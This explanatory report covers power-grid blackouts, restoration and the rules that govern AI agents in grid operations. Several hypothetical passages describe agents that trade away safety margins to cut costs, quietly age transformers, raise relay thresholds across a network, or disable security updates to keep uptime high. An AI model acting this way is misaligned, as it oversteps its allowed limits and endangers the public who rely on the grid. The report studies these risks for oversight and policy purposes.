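The Spanish government's report describes three main electrical islands, two fed from France and one from Morocco, with others built around hydroelectric plants. At 14:34, the Moroccan connection tripped and operators had to restart the southern island. The first fuel-burning plant connected at 15:14, and 13 were running six hours later. By 22:30, operators had restored power to about half of Spain's demand.

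Several plants legally required to black-start could not do so stably and joined only when power arrived from another island, which slowed the rebuilding of the main network. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), which summarises ENTSO-E's factual report, also mentions failed first attempts and lines that tripped repeatedly. In Portugal, the first black-start plant did not start successfully until 16:11 Spanish time, more than three and a half hours into the blackout.

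Communications problems caused further delay. Some distribution companies couldn't operate their substations remotely even after power returned, so they had to send crews, and control rooms sometimes had trouble reaching them. Portugal's transmission grid was back by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00. Reconnecting customers took longer, and 99.95 percent of Spanish demand had power by 07:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls this recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

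Power was restored quickly in large part because neighbouring countries still had electricity. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that France supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW. Spanish gas plants increased their output from about 5,000 MW before the blackout to about 12,000 MW, while the nuclear plants took no part in the restoration. If the collapse had spread across western Europe, Spain would have had to rely much more on its own black-start plants, including those that failed.

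Northern Portugal's grid restarted from Tapada do Outeiro, a 990 MW gas plant kept only as a reserve, with no market sales. An agent told to cut costs could easily recommend closing such a plant because it earns nothing in an ordinary month. After the blackout, Portugal's government decided to keep Tapada do Outeiro available until at least 2030 and to add black-start capability at two more sites. According to Digital Substation, the European expert panel called for black-start tests every three years and after major changes to voltage regulators or protection systems.

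### The night Texas nearly lost its grid

A restart could go much worse if many power plants were out of action, as they were in Texas during the February 2021 winter storm. Freezing equipment and a shortage of natural gas left an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). That was nearly half the state grid's record winter demand.

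Shortly before 2:00 a.m. on February 15, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, plants in Texas were allowed to disconnect to protect their machinery, and the grid could have lost many more of them. The frequency reached a low of 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which relays would have started to cut off customers automatically. If it had stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz, the nine minutes could have run out without triggering the relays.

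ERCOT's operators saved the grid by ordering utilities to disconnect customers. The cuts reached 20,000 MW, the largest that operators had ever ordered in the United States, according to FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). ERCOT had planned to rotate the cuts among neighbourhoods. But so much generation was unavailable that utilities had few customers left to rotate, according to ERCOT slides republished by Desdemona Despair (2021). Some people went without power for four days.

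If the whole grid had collapsed, ERCOT expected an outage of weeks or even months. *FERC and others say Texas relies too much on natural gas* (OK Energy Today, 2023) reports that all 28 of ERCOT's black-start plants used natural gas as their main fuel, and that most had an outage or trouble starting during the storm. The cold that was pushing the grid towards collapse had therefore also weakened the plants needed to restart it. Texas also has only small links to other grids, so it couldn't have counted on the kind of help Spain got from France.

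The eastern US grid has had the same problem. During a storm in December 2022, 155 of its units capable of a black start became unavailable, according to Texas RE's *Blackstart Capability Study*. After studying the Texas plants, FERC recommended that grid operators include a variety of fuels in their restoration plans where they can. Operators could also check how many black-start plants would work in the same weather that might cause a collapse, because one gas shortage might stop all 28 plants that a plan counts on.

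### Equipment that takes years to replace

A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build it to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported waits of up to four years in February 2025. By late 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold most of their output through 2028, and some buyers reported waits of up to seven years.

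Losing a transformer rarely means losing power for as long as a new one takes to arrive, because utilities keep spares, borrow from one another and reroute power. In March 2025, a transformer fire at a London substation cut off about 70,000 customers and closed Heathrow Airport, but flights resumed that evening. The number of transformers lost matters more than the wait for any one replacement. A utility with five suitable spares might replace three burnt transformers within a few months. If it lost 30, it would have to wait for the factory to deliver the other 25.

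An agent would find it hard to burn out many transformers quickly, because relays would disconnect them first. It could wear them out slowly without tripping anything. Under a standard engineering rule for ordinary paper insulation, the rate of ageing at a temperature of T degrees Celsius, compared with the rate at 98 degrees, is

2^((T − 98)/6)

Insulation at 110 degrees therefore ages four times as fast. If an agent saved money by running a group of transformers at that temperature all year, insulation that should last 40 years would last about ten, and many transformers might need replacing around the same time. Engineers could spot this from temperature readings long before the first failure if someone were responsible for checking them.

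Gradual wear led to an accident that destroyed much of the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant, the largest in Russia, on August 17, 2009. The plant's turbines vibrated strongly in a middle range of output, so operators should have passed through that range as rarely as possible. The night before the accident, a fire disrupted communications at another hydroelectric plant, and the regional dispatcher gave Sayano-Shushenskaya the job of balancing supply and demand. Sayano-Shushenskaya's automatic control system adjusted the output of turbine unit 2 before the others, so unit 2 passed through the vibration range several times.

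According to the official investigation, vibration had cracked many of the bolts that held down the turbine's cover. A continuous vibration monitoring system installed that year was not yet in service. When the bolts failed, water threw the cover and rotor into the turbine hall and flooded the hall, killing 75 people. The flood also cut power to the gates that should have stopped the water, and staff took more than an hour to close them by hand. The first turbine returned to service in February 2010, but the plant was not back to full capacity until November 2014.

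No AI was involved, and the worn bolts were a maintenance failure. But the automatic system added to wear that it did not measure while controlling output in a way that was sensible for the grid, and an AI agent could do the same. Blackouts can happen without much physical damage, as in Spain, where the whole grid went down but nearly everything on it still worked. Serious damage can also happen without a blackout. The Siberian grid lost more than 4,000 MW in the accident and kept running, partly because automatic devices disconnected aluminium smelters.

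### Processes that an abrupt stop can ruin

Some factories suffer lasting damage from a blackout that leaves the grid unharmed. An aluminium smelter passes a large current through hundreds of pots, which keeps their contents molten at about 960 degrees Celsius. After four or five hours without power, the metal and salts begin to solidify, and workers may have to dig out or rebuild the pots. In December 2016, a transmission fault cut power to a smelter in Portland, Australia, for about five hours. The smelter's production fell to roughly a third of its previous level, repairs took months, and governments agreed to more than A$200 million in support.

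Advance warning helps, but recovery can still take weeks. Samsung had time to shut down its chip factory in Austin during the Texas storm, but still needed about six weeks to get close to normal output. It estimated the loss at the equivalent of roughly $270 million to $360 million.

An agent choosing which customers to disconnect could easily overlook such costs. A smelter is an attractive choice in an emergency because disconnecting it can free several hundred megawatts within seconds. A smelter can tolerate an hour's interruption quite well, but an agent without information about the pots might leave it off for ten hours.

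A nuclear reactor needs power for cooling even after it shuts down. Emergency generators kept Spain's reactors cool until 14:46, when all the plants confirmed that outside power had returned. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. A grid collapse wouldn't cause such an accident unless the backups also failed, but the longer the grid is down, the more likely they are to fail or run short of fuel.

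### How a long outage spreads to other services

Most essential services have backup power for a limited time. A mobile phone mast may have batteries for a few hours, while a hospital may have enough diesel for several days. Fuel deliveries can extend that time, but depots and filling stations also need electricity to pump fuel. Water can keep flowing from elevated tanks until they run dry, and then hospitals, firefighters and some cooling systems lose their water supply.

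During the Iberian blackout, hospitals mostly kept working on generators, but internet traffic fell to 17 percent of normal. The Canary Islands have a separate grid and never lost power, but phone faults there still kept people from reaching emergency services for several hours. The blackout may have caused at least eight deaths, including those of three members of a family in Spain, apparently poisoned by generator exhaust, and a Portuguese woman whose home ventilator ran out of battery.

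In Texas, some of the power cuts that ERCOT ordered also hit gas wells and compressors, which reduced the fuel reaching power plants and so reduced the power supply further. Burst pipes and power cuts at treatment plants disrupted the water supply, and at the peak more than 14 million people had to boil their water or had no water.

The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from exposure to cold. A BuzzFeed News analysis, which compared deaths that week with the normal number, put the toll at about 700. Both figures include people the storm would have killed even without the blackout. But many of the victims froze in homes without heating, so the four-day outage was probably much deadlier than the one in Iberia, even though it affected fewer people. The weather during an outage matters as much as its length, and grids are most likely to fail when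 people most need heating or cooling.

Puerto Rico had a far longer blackout after Hurricane Maria in September 2017, and some areas waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, in a population of about 3.3 million. The hurricane also wrecked roads and homes, so the figure is an upper limit on deaths from the blackout in that period.

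### Whether an agent's mistake could do $100 billion of damage

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion in economic damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That works out to about $143 per person per day without power, which is plausible for a rich country. Estimates of the US cost of the 2003 blackout ran from $4 billion to $10 billion, or $100 to $250 per person per day if 40 million Americans lost power for a day on average.

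Accidents have come nowhere near 700 million person-days in the cases below. The average durations are rough.

| Blackout | People affected | Average duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 2003 | 50 million | About 1 day | About 50 million |
| Java and Bali, 2005 | 100 million | About 7 hours | About 30 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | About half a day | About 30 million |
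| GovAI's $100 billion case | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million |

The blackout in Java and Bali cut power to as many people as in GovAI's case, after a single transmission line failed and protective devices malfunctioned. An agent's mistake could in principle cause a blackout of that size on a large enough grid. Keeping 100 million people without power for a week would be much harder, because operators start restoring the grid at once and usually have most of it back within a day or two.

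Equipment could burn out at dozens of sites, but only if protection failed at all of them. An agent that only controls dispatch couldn't cause that, but an agent that manages relay settings might. Suppose relays keep disconnecting healthy lines and transformers, and a utility tells an agent to reduce these false trips. The agent raises the trip thresholds across the network, and everything seems fine until a severe overload, when the relays leave transformers connected long enough to burn out. For this to happen, the overload would have to be widespread, and someone would have to have let the agent change every relay without an independent review.

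The restart could also fail repeatedly. Black-start plants might be out of fuel, or telephones might stop working before crews reached substations. If operators blamed an agent for the collapse, they would have to run the restoration without it, perhaps after years of relying on it. An agent might also have weakened the restoration plan by cutting fuel stocks or postponing tests to save money.

Texas probably came closer to this scale than any of the blackouts in the table, although its grid never collapsed. ERCOT's grid serves about 26 million people. If all of them had lost power for four weeks, within the range ERCOT feared, the total would have been about 730 million person-days. The damage could therefore reach GovAI's level if one large grid went down and could not restart, even without a continental collapse.

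An agent could have pushed the Texas grid into collapse, for example by forecasting demand a few thousand megawatts too low, so that operators ordered power cuts five minutes later than they did. But the storm had already disabled half the generation and much of the black-start capacity. On a mild day, with working relays and black-start plants, the same mistake would more likely cause an outage of hours. An agent acting alone is therefore unlikely to do $100 billion of damage to a grid. The risk is greatest when its mistake coincides with extreme weather, or when it has also weakened the grid's protection systems or its ability to restart.

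## What regulators require of AI in infrastructure operations

In December 2026, every step the cost-cutting agent took would probably have been legal in both the European Union and the United States. Grid operators in both places must follow the N-1 rule, whether a person or a program makes the decisions, and the agent followed it until the first line failed. The EU also has a law on AI in critical infrastructure, but the relevant part doesn't apply until December 2027. Government agencies have published guidance that would have kept the agent away from the grid, but the guidance is non-binding.

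### Safety components in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including any AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them and entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

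The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't count. But AI does count if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

The cost-cutting agent is a borderline case. Its owner would call it an optimisation tool, but a regulator could argue that a faulty dispatch agent might black out a region in winter. The owner could reply that relays and reserves would prevent that. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would support the owner, because they exclude AI that optimises cost or efficiency without directly protecting anything. Under the guidelines, regulators should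 also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission wrote this draft before the final text of the amendment.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle which AI systems in grid operations are high-risk. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, which suggests that AI with direct control of a power grid could be too. But AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is not, because the Commission considers the link to harm too indirect. The Commission still accepts that a malfunction could mislead companies in the market and affect the stability of the grid. The same reasoning would exclude most advisory tools that grid operators use today from the high-risk category.

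In cloud computing, the act classifies an AI system that controls a data centre's fire alarms as high-risk, but not one that optimises the network. An agent that could rewrite the address records for a whole cloud region might therefore face lighter rules than one that controls the fire alarms. This is partly because ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a passage of the act, describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". That description fits an alarm but not a controller that the system depends on.

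The draft guidelines also concentrate on AI that protects the physical integrity of infrastructure. A blackout can kill people without damaging any equipment.

A system is high-risk under these guidelines only if its user is a "critical entity", a company that a national government has designated as essential. The same AI would be outside the category at any other company, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Agents that run household car chargers would almost certainly be outside the category.

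### What high-risk status would change

The provider of a high-risk system has to identify and reduce its foreseeable risks, keep logs, and design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. The system must also be robust to errors that arise when it interacts with other systems. A grid engineer could foresee that an agent told to cut costs would use up spare capacity, so an honest assessment would probably have led to a limit on how much it could use. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the act doesn't prohibit full automation, though oversight can include limits the AI cannot override.

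For infrastructure, though, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve the system before use. A utility that builds its own agent from a general-purpose model would normally be the provider, so it would assess its own system. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by September 2, 2027, three months before the rules apply.

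Systems already in use on December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private grid company could install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new duties. If replacing the agent's language model counts as a significant change, most agents would lose the exemption within months. Otherwise, a company could make its agent far more capable and keep the exemption.

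### Grid standards in the United States

NERC's reliability standards are binding once FERC approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. NERC wrote them for people and conventional software, and no standard specifically for AI appears to be in force. But the existing standards apply to the company that runs the grid, so the company can't excuse a violation by blaming an AI agent.

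The operating standards require certified human operators in the control room and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. If the grid exceeds a limit whose violation could cause a cascade, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back within that limit. A company could comply with these standards and still let an agent adjust the output of its power plants, much as automatic generation control already does. In the hypothetical blackout, the second line failed while the operators still had time left under the rules.

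NERC's security standards would restrict an agent more often. A utility must authorise and record changes to the software on its important control systems, and at the largest control centres it must also test the changes first. It must train and background-check every person with access to these systems, and it's unclear how these requirements would apply to an agent with its own login. The standards are also written as if the utility controls the hardware, which makes it hard to run control software on a cloud company's servers. NERC has been working on revisions to allow this. In the meantime, this obstacle has probably, though unintentionally, done more to keep language models away from grid controls than any rule about AI.

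The security standards cover a computer system only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They may not cover an agent that recommends next week's power plant schedule, even if its recommendations gradually use up the grid's margins.

### Official advice on AI agents

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology that recommends falling back to older automation or manual control. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and warned that AI could make cascading failures more likely by coupling actions more tightly. They advise companies to insist on being able to switch off AI features in the equipment they buy, and to log an AI system's actions under its own identity. The agencies acknowledge that existing technical standards for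 AI mostly suit office computing.

A second document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), goes further. Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote it and released it on May 1, according to CISA (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to have people decide in advance which actions need approval, and to prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record their actions. The agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates because its task is to maximise uptime and updates require a restart.

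A company that followed the agencies' advice would never have let the cost-cutting agent run a regional grid. The agencies put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, the opposite of the agent's instructions. They also recommend a Massachusetts Institute of Technology method for finding dangers in how components interact, even when each component works properly. They advise having agents check one another, but this is less effective if the agents share a model.

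The agencies note at the start of the document that agents are already operating in critical infrastructure and defence, and increasingly so. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, unless most of this work is low-risk or many organisations had already gone beyond that advice.

### Montana, South Korea and China

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's right to own and use computers, but it also covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. The company that deploys the AI must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An early version of the bill would have required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The final law requires only the policy, which the company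 may write after deployment, and a plan that meets federal requirements is enough. The owner of the cost-cutting agent could therefore comply without changing how the agent operates.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lists energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities among its "high-impact" uses of AI. Companies that offer AI for these uses must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Officials indicated when the law took effect that very few existing systems would count as high-impact, because a person still takes part in most decisions. If that interpretation holds, the law would apply mainly to autonomous agents, but a company could avoid it by having someone approve the agent's proposals without really checking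 them.

China's government plan for AI in the energy industries sets deployment targets, while the country's binding rules mostly concern the security of control systems. Regulations in force since January 2025 require power companies to separate the networks that control equipment from their office networks, and to pass data between them only through special isolation devices. This would make it difficult for a model in a public cloud to operate a substation, but it wouldn't affect a model that a company runs inside its own control network, a setup that a firm as large as State Grid could afford.

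The table shows how each set of rules would have affected the cost-cutting agent.

| Rules | Binding in December 2026? | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU grid guideline and NERC operating standards | Yes | Stop any step that breaks the N-1 rule, allow the rest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, from December 2027 | Slow it and record its actions, if it counts as high-risk |
| NERC security standards | Yes | Slow its installation and updates |
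| CISA's guidance on operational technology | No | Slow it by limiting control without a person |
| Five-country guidance on agents | No | Stop it, if the company follows the advice |
| Montana's act | Yes | Require a policy but no particular limit |
| South Korea's act | Yes, with a grace period on fines | Add supervision and records, if it counts as high-impact |
| China's network rules | Yes | Slow it if it runs in a public cloud |

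### Approval before use or liability after

None of these laws requires a regulator to test a grid agent before a company switches it on. Aircraft and nuclear reactors do need a regulator's approval before they operate. Testing a grid agent would be difficult because its effect depends on the rest of the grid, including other companies' agents, and the results could be out of date within months. An examiner could still ask which margins the agent is allowed to use up, and the owner of the cost-cutting agent might not have been able to answer that well.

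The alternative is to let companies decide and make them pay for the damage. That works only if they pay most of it, and the law often protects utilities from paying. Julius Strauss, 77, fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building during the 1977 blackout in New York. In 1985, the state's highest court ruled that he couldn't sue the power company because his landlord, not he, was its customer for the lighting there. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability for a citywide blackout manageable. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits over the 2021 storm.

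Such limits affect what an agent will do, because an agent that minimises its owner's costs will ignore costs that fall on others. Suppose that reducing a margin saves a company $17.5 million a year, the cost of extra margin in the earlier example of five lines to a city, but raises the yearly chance of a $5 billion blackout by one percentage point. This adds $50 million a year to the public's expected costs. If the company would pay only $50 million after a blackout, its own expected costs rise by just $500,000 a year, so its agent would reduce the margin. For comparison, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a large blackout in 2008 that began after an engineer switched off protection relays during a repair.

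From December 9, 2026, new EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. People can claim for death, injury and damage to private property. The rules exclude business losses, so a smelter that loses its pots can't use them. A claimant also has to show that the product was defective, which would be hard if the agent did what its owner had asked. The European Commission had also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

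### Who answers for an agent's action

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. The five-country guidance describes how this could happen when several agents share a task. Each agent makes a small decision with limited information, and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell afterwards which decision caused the error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each company to name in advance who is accountable for an agent.

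Grid law avoids much of this difficulty by holding the grid operator responsible whatever tools it uses. That gives the operator a reason to demand information and guarantees from the AI supplier. This approach works less well if ten utilities buy the same agent and it makes the same mistake at all of them. Each utility would be responsible for its own area, but only the supplier could have seen the pattern, and NERC's standards impose no duties on the supplier.

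### Incident reports and manual fallback

Regulators mostly learn about failures after customers lose service. US utilities must report an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of demand that lasts more than 15 minutes, or an outage that affects more than 50,000 customers for an hour. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends the next morning may not count as irreversible, though the provider would still have to report it if it caused deaths or serious harm to property. China gives operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report a major cybersecurity incident.

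These rules wouldn't have produced any reports during the month in which the cost-cutting agent used up its margins. They also wouldn't cover a case where an interlock blocked an agent's dangerous command. Aviation has a better system for near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers, who receive some protection from penalties in return. A similar system for AI agents could reveal that the same model had made the same mistake at several companies. Companies would need some assurance that their reports wouldn't be used in lawsuits, but that protection would make liability less effective.

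Rules on manual fallback are also incomplete. The AI Act will require a way to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but a power grid may take an hour or more to reach one. NERC already has a more demanding rule for the loss of a control centre. Grid operators must have a backup and test it every year by running from it for at least two hours. Regulators could require the same test with the agent switched off. Without such a rule, the backup centre would probably run the same agent, and the annual test would not check whether staff could manage without it.

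### Strict rules and voluntary limits

Opponents of strict rules argue that they can keep safer technology out of use. US nuclear plants relied on analogue protection systems long after other industries had switched to digital ones, partly because licensing the change was slow and expensive. The country's first fully digital reactor protection system went into service in 2011 at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Digital systems can test themselves continuously, but a single software fault can disable several channels at once, so the regulator had some reason to be cautious.

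The AI Act could create a similar problem. The Commission lists AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as an example of a high-risk system. A company that adds an AI monitor to warn of thin margins might therefore take on all the high-risk duties, while a company that runs only the cost-cutting agent might not. The European Union conceded in its amending law that complying with the act had been more burdensome than expected.

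Texas's experience with winter blackouts is a strong argument against relying on advice. After a freeze caused rolling blackouts in the state in February 2011, FERC and NERC recommended that power plants protect their equipment against cold, but many didn't. Plants in Texas compete to sell power, and one that paid for insulation would have had higher costs than its rivals in every mild winter. Ten years later, another freeze nearly brought down the grid, and binding rules on winter preparation followed. Companies that follow the advice on AI agents would make a similar sacrifice, since an agent that waits for approval or leaves margins unused saves less money.

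This argument applies less to utilities with a monopoly than to traders and cloud companies, though utility managers still have budgets to meet.

### Rules by sector or by AI system

The EU began with one set of rules for high-risk AI in every industry but has moved partly towards rules for each sector. The 2026 amendment took AI in machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to avoid overlaps between the two laws.

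Supporters of general AI rules can point out that sector regulators know little about language models, and that a utility, a bank and a cloud company may all use the same one. Each regulator would see only its own sector's part of a shared flaw. But the main difficulty with the AI Act in this area is deciding which systems it covers, which a grid rule avoids. A requirement that a grid survive the loss of any two important lines on hot days would apply equally to the cost-cutting agent, an older optimisation program and a human planner.

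Great Britain has a rule of this kind that would apply to the example of a million household agents switching on car chargers in the same minute. Since 2022, new home and workplace chargers sold there have had to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a price signal or a schedule, although the owner can cancel the delay. The delay would spread the 7,000 MW jump in demand over ten minutes, at about 700 MW a minute, which gives reserves time to respond. The regulation doesn't mention AI, and it works whether or not the agents share a model.
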